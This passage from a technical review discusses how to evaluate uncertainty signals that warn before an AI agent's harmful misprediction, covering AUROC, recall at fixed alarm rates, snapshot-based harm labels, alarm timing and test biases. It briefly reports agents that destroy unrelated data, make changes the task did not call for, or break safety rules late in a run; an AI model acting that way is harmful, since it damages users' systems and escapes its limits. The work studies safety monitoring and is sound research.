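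| Policy | Check costs 1 cent | Check costs $5 | Check costs $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Check after an alarm | $10,010 | $15,175 | $61,750 |
| Check every action | $100 | $50,000 | $500,000 |

The detector is the best choice only if a check costs between about $1.12 and $39. Below that range, the agent should check everything. Above it, checking the false alarms costs more than the damage the detector prevents. Listing a folder costs so little that the agent can do it before every deletion without a detector, but a detector could be useful for deciding when to ask a person.

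### Equal AUROC, unequal damage

AUROC, the usual measure, doesn't account for how much damage each wrong prediction would cause. Suppose an agent makes ten right predictions and five wrong ones. Four of the wrong ones would each destroy a log file worth $1, and the fifth would destroy a home directory worth $1,000. Two detectors each score four of the wrong predictions above all the right ones and the remaining wrong one below them, so both have an AUROC of 0.8. An agent that checks its four highest-scoring predictions saves $1,003 if the detector ranks a log-file error last, but only $4 if it ranks the home-directory error last.

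Counting only harmful mispredictions as the cases to detect removes this problem, but AUROC still averages over alarm rates that no one would accept. Consider two more detectors for the 10,000 actions:

| How the detector ranks the 50 harmful mispredictions | AUROC | Caught with 100 alarms | Caught with 4,030 alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 above everything else, 20 at random | 0.80 | 30 | 38 |
| All 50 at random places within the top 4,030 | 0.80 | 1 | 50 |

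Only the detector in the top row is useful if a person can answer 100 questions, but the one in the bottom row is better if a program can check 4,000 actions. A test should therefore fix the alarm rate in advance and report *recall*, the share of harmful mispredictions caught at that rate. With alarms on 1% of actions, recall is 60% in the top row and about 2% in the bottom row.

Few published results include the share of harmful mispredictions that an uncertainty signal catches. Hansen and Wang's correlation of about 0.80 between uncertainty and rollout quality isn't enough to calculate it. Neither is the average coverage of an error bound, because the errors that exceed the bound may include all the harmful ones.

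A *risk-coverage curve* shows the trade-off at every alarm rate. It plots the error rate among the actions the agent carries out against coverage, the share of actions it carries out, when those with the lowest uncertainty scores go first. Coverage in this sense is unrelated to error bounds. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, drew such curves for eight open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters, scoring each function call before execution. Their best score adds up how improbable the tokens that matter were under the model, such as function names and argument values, and skips tokens that the syntax requires.

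This score had an AUROC of 0.78 on all the answerable tasks combined. On requests that needed several calls to functions chosen from a list, refusing the most uncertain 30% raised accuracy on the rest from 79% to 86%. In 1,000 such requests, the agent would refuse 112 of the 210 it would have gotten wrong, along with 188 it would have gotten right. Refusing 300 at random would prevent only 63 errors on average.

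The ranking of methods also depended on the measure. Semantic entropy, with calls grouped by their structure, had a lower AUROC than the plain improbability of the whole call (0.74 compared with 0.76). But when the agent could refuse 30% of requests, semantic entropy was slightly better for selecting which ones to refuse.

Ye and colleagues label a call right if it matches the reference answer, so their curves show how often the agent makes a wrong call, not how much damage it does. The same curves would measure harm if they plotted average loss instead of error rate, but that would require a record of what each call did.

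### Finding out what really happened

A tester has to know the true outcome to label a prediction as wrong, and a simulator provides it directly. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to language models with a "reference world", which consists of an environment's complete state, history and rules. The model sees only part of this, and any claim that contradicts the reference world counts as a hallucination.

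The reference worlds come from small grid-based games, chess and recorded work in a Linux terminal. The terminal part has 529 questions, with answers based on differences in the file system before and after commands. GPT-5.5 got 5.9% of these questions wrong overall, but 23.1% of those where the right answer was that the available output isn't enough to tell. An agent making this kind of error would state what `scratch` contains when it should say that it hasn't looked.

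The grid games are closer to outcome prediction because some questions are about what will happen next, such as which squares will still be passable as a flood spreads. GPT-5.5 got 25.3% of the questions about causes and effects wrong, compared with 0.4% of those about what it could see. Letting two Claude models reason at length made them slightly worse at cause and effect. Liu and colleagues labeled wrong answers but not harm, and they didn't test whether an uncertainty score would have flagged the errors. A language model wrote the terminal questions, and the researchers kept only those it rated as difficult, so 5.9% is not a base rate for ordinary work.

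Real software usually has no reference world, but a tester can save a snapshot before and after each action. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) studies agents that continue after a block of database commands fails partway through. The researchers saved the database before the failed block, after it and at the end of the run, then labelled three kinds of harm: applying a change twice, destroying unrelated data, and making a change that the task didn't call for. Even with complete snapshots, two annotators agreed on whether the agent had done something harmful in only 169 of 200 cases.

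Labels miss more harms without the snapshots. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compares language-model judges given different evidence. In two environments, a judge that read only the record of the agent's actions and messages found 53% of the confirmed harms. Adding the verdicts of a judge that inspected the final state raised this to 94%. On a set of desktop-computer tasks, the same addition raised the share from 67% to 77%.

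A test that relied on the transcript alone would label many harmful actions as harmless. If an uncertainty score flagged those actions, the test would count the correct warnings as false alarms.

### Detectors tested on robot failures

Robotics has the most tests with recorded failures. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful runs because a robot can fail in too many ways to list. At each moment, it computes a score from the robot's observations, its planned actions or both. Like *SAFE*, it raises an alarm when the score crosses a time-dependent threshold set from successful runs, so its guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures.

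The most reliable of the nine scores compared uses a network that turns familiar observations into standard random noise. If the result for a new observation lies unusually far from zero, the observation is unfamiliar. The score measures novelty and doesn't involve predicting what the next action will do.

Their main measure, *balanced accuracy*, averages the share of failed runs that raised an alarm and the share of successful runs that didn't. Guessing gives 50%. FAIL-Detect averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robot arms that folded towels and cleaned up spills. Both figures use whichever score did best in each setting, which makes them somewhat optimistic. On the 10,000 actions above, a detector with both shares at 76% would catch 38 of the 50 harmful mispredictions and raise 2,388 false alarms.

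Ward and colleagues also tested their monitor, which had responded to changed friction in simulation, on a real two-armed robot that a technician controlled remotely to do cable work in a data center. The world model's uncertainty identified 95.1% of the failed runs, a version of FAIL-Detect's best score identified 91.3%, and the world model's observed prediction error identified 87.5%. All three methods correctly classified between 86% and 89% of the normal runs as normal.

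But there were only nine failed runs and seven normal ones. The percentages are averages over 32 recalibrations, so the gap between 95.1% and 91.3% is about a third of one failed run. Even a detector that caught all nine failures could have a true miss rate of up to 28% (at 95% confidence).

Both studies labelled task failures, and neither measured whether a score identifies the world model's wrong predictions. In the cable work, the typical failure was a dropped cable, which may or may not have caused damage. Ward and colleagues did compute prediction error, but they used it as a competing warning signal rather than as the outcome to detect. A robot can fail after a correct prediction or succeed after a wrong one, so these results provide little evidence about whether the scores catch harmful mispredictions.

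### Alarms that come too late

A detector's *warning time* is the interval between its alarm and the first step the agent can't undo. If someone needs 30 seconds to respond, an alarm 5 seconds before a deletion should count as a miss.

Most measures ignore whether an alarm comes before the harm. Ward and colleagues classify each run by its highest smoothed score, so an alarm after the cable has dropped counts as a success, although uncertainty did rise before the drop in the one failure they illustrate. Xu and colleagues report the average time of detection and found that one rival method usually raised its alarm after a successful run would already have ended. In their simulated examples, alarms from their own best score came when a part slipped out of the gripper or the robot dropped a hammer. That is fast, but it would be too late to prevent damage if the dropped object were fragile.

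*Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) uses a measure that penalizes late alarms. On nine simulated tasks, its detector classified 79% of runs correctly but scored 64% on that measure. Its alarms came, on average, 47% of the way through the maximum run length. None of these measures accounts for when irreversible damage occurs, which someone would have to mark in each recording.

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested several kinds of score for tool-using agents on five language models. Scores that compare repeated runs were often the best at identifying failures. Like UProp, though, they can be computed only after the run, so their warning time is normally negative.

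### How a test can flatter a detector

Labelling mistakes distort the ranking of uncertainty methods when they are related to the methods' scores. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that mistakes unrelated to the score add noise to AUROC without favoring any method.

Suppose a model gives 100 short and 100 long answers, and 80 of each are correct. Length then carries no information about correctness, and a score that marks long answers as uncertain has an AUROC of 0.5. If an automatic grader wrongly rejects 40% of the correct long answers, it accepts 80 short answers and 48 long ones, and the same score's AUROC rises to 0.67.

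Santilli and colleagues found this effect in real tests with eight uncertainty scores, four models and seven ways of grading answers. Answer length alone was a competitive uncertainty score when the grader compared wording, but it ranked last when a language model judged the answers. The language model's grades were also among the closest to those people gave on a set of 450 answers.

They still advise checking any such judge against human grades, and warn against using the same model to grade answers and compute the uncertainty score. A similar bias could arise for outcome predictions, because a long list of changed files is both less probable as text and more likely to fail an exact comparison.

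Choosing a threshold or method after seeing the test failures can also make a detector look better than it is. If a test contains five harmful mispredictions, a developer can set the threshold just below the lowest of their five uncertainty scores and report that the detector caught them all. A new harmful misprediction from the same source would still have a one in six chance of scoring below that threshold and being missed.

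Choosing the better formula for each model after seeing the results would also overstate how well the method works. With one model on customer-service tasks, Bouchard and Chauhan got an AUROC of 0.23 from the probability of the agent's first action and 0.73 from the average over all its actions. For most of the other models, the first action's probability worked better.

Xu and colleagues calibrated their thresholds using only successful runs. Thresholds from familiar conditions performed poorly on real robots when conditions changed, sometimes flagging nearly every successful run. Results improved when the threshold came from successful runs under the changed conditions, but an agent facing a new situation for the first time has no such runs.

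Pooling different kinds of action can also mislead. Suppose a right prediction about reading a file gets an uncertainty score of 0.1 and a wrong one 0.2, while a right prediction about a deletion gets 0.6 and a wrong one 0.7. The AUROC is 1 within each kind but 0.75 when they are pooled, and a threshold of 0.5 would stop every deletion and no file reads. Pooling over time has a similar effect. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* reports that combining all stages of a run hid overconfidence that appeared only in the late stages. The agents' stated confidence also didn't reliably beat a baseline that used only the current step number, so a fair test should include that baseline.

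Finally, most tests contain too few harmful cases. If a detector misses none of $n$ independent cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

at 95% confidence. Zero misses in 30 cases allows a miss rate of about 10%, and zero misses in 300 allows about 1%. The cases also have to be independent. Three hundred variations on ten scenarios may contain little more information than ten cases, for which the limit is 26%.

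If 50 in 10,000 actions involve a harmful misprediction, collecting 300 of them would take about 60,000 actions. Testers can plant harmful cases instead, but then the share of alarms that are real in the test doesn't predict the share in ordinary use. If half of the test cases were harmful, 89% of the alarms from the detector at the beginning of this section would be real, compared with under 4% in ordinary use.

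### A direct test

A test of whether uncertainty signals catch harmful mispredictions would need a record of what the agent predicted, which most agent benchmarks lack. It could work like this:

1. Choose the thresholds, the alarm rates and the rule for combining scores on separate cases, and then leave them alone.
2. Start the agent in a copy of a real system that includes its background services. Before each action, save a snapshot, the world model's outcome prediction and every uncertainty score.
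3. Carry out the action whatever the scores are. Save a second snapshot immediately and a third after the system's scheduled jobs have run, since some damage appears only at midnight.
4. Have a program compare the predicted changes with the real ones. This gives the label for prediction error.
5. Have at least two people judge the harm from the snapshots and estimate its cost, without seeing the prediction or the scores.
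6. For each action that was both wrongly predicted and harmful, restore the system to its earlier state, give the agent the true outcome in place of the prediction, and let it choose again several times.

The last step separates harmful mispredictions from bad judgement. If the agent usually declines to delete `scratch` once it knows that the folder contains a colleague's results, the wrong prediction led to the loss. If it deletes the folder anyway, bad judgement did.

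The test needs two sets of actions. The first, perhaps 10,000 actions from ordinary work, would show how often harmful mispredictions occur and how many false alarms each method raises. The second would contain planted cases to measure each method's recall for the four ways a prediction can fail: chance, too little training data, systematic error and changed rules. With 300 harmful cases of each kind, 1,200 in all, a method that missed none of one kind would have a miss rate of at most about 1% for that kind.

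Results for each kind of misprediction matter because an average can hide complete failure on some kinds. A detector that caught every case caused by too little data or by chance, and none caused by systematic error or changed rules, could have a recall of 50%. It might work well for an agent in a stable, well-documented system with many rare tools, but it could miss most of the harm in a system that colleagues change every week.

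A second round should let the alarms stop the agent and compare the total damage with and without alarms, starting from the same snapshots. This round is needed because a correct warning doesn't guarantee a better result. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) compares agents that receive no predictions, receive them as advice, or have to obey them. Stricter enforcement of the predictions did not by itself make the agents safer, and some agents broke safety rules later in a run even when the predictions about individual actions had been correct. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) likewise notes that predicting failure accurately isn't enough to make an intervention work.

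No published test of agents on computers seems to combine these steps. The closest work is in photo repair, where *Look Before You Restore* (2026) tests a model that predicts, before each editing step, how likely the step is to do harm. The paper compares these predictions with the labelled results of 2,147 possible steps. The predicted probability of harm separated harmful from harmless steps with an AUROC of 0.73, 0.07 and 0.12 higher than two alternatives. The paper computes its confidence intervals by treating all steps that start from the same original picture as one group, and a test with many variants of one scenario should do the same.

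The researchers also compared methods at fixed rates of harm. When they allowed harm in 10% or 15% of cases, skipping steps by predicted harm gave better results than skipping them by predicted benefit. At 5%, the choice made no difference. The confidence intervals for all three comparisons included zero.
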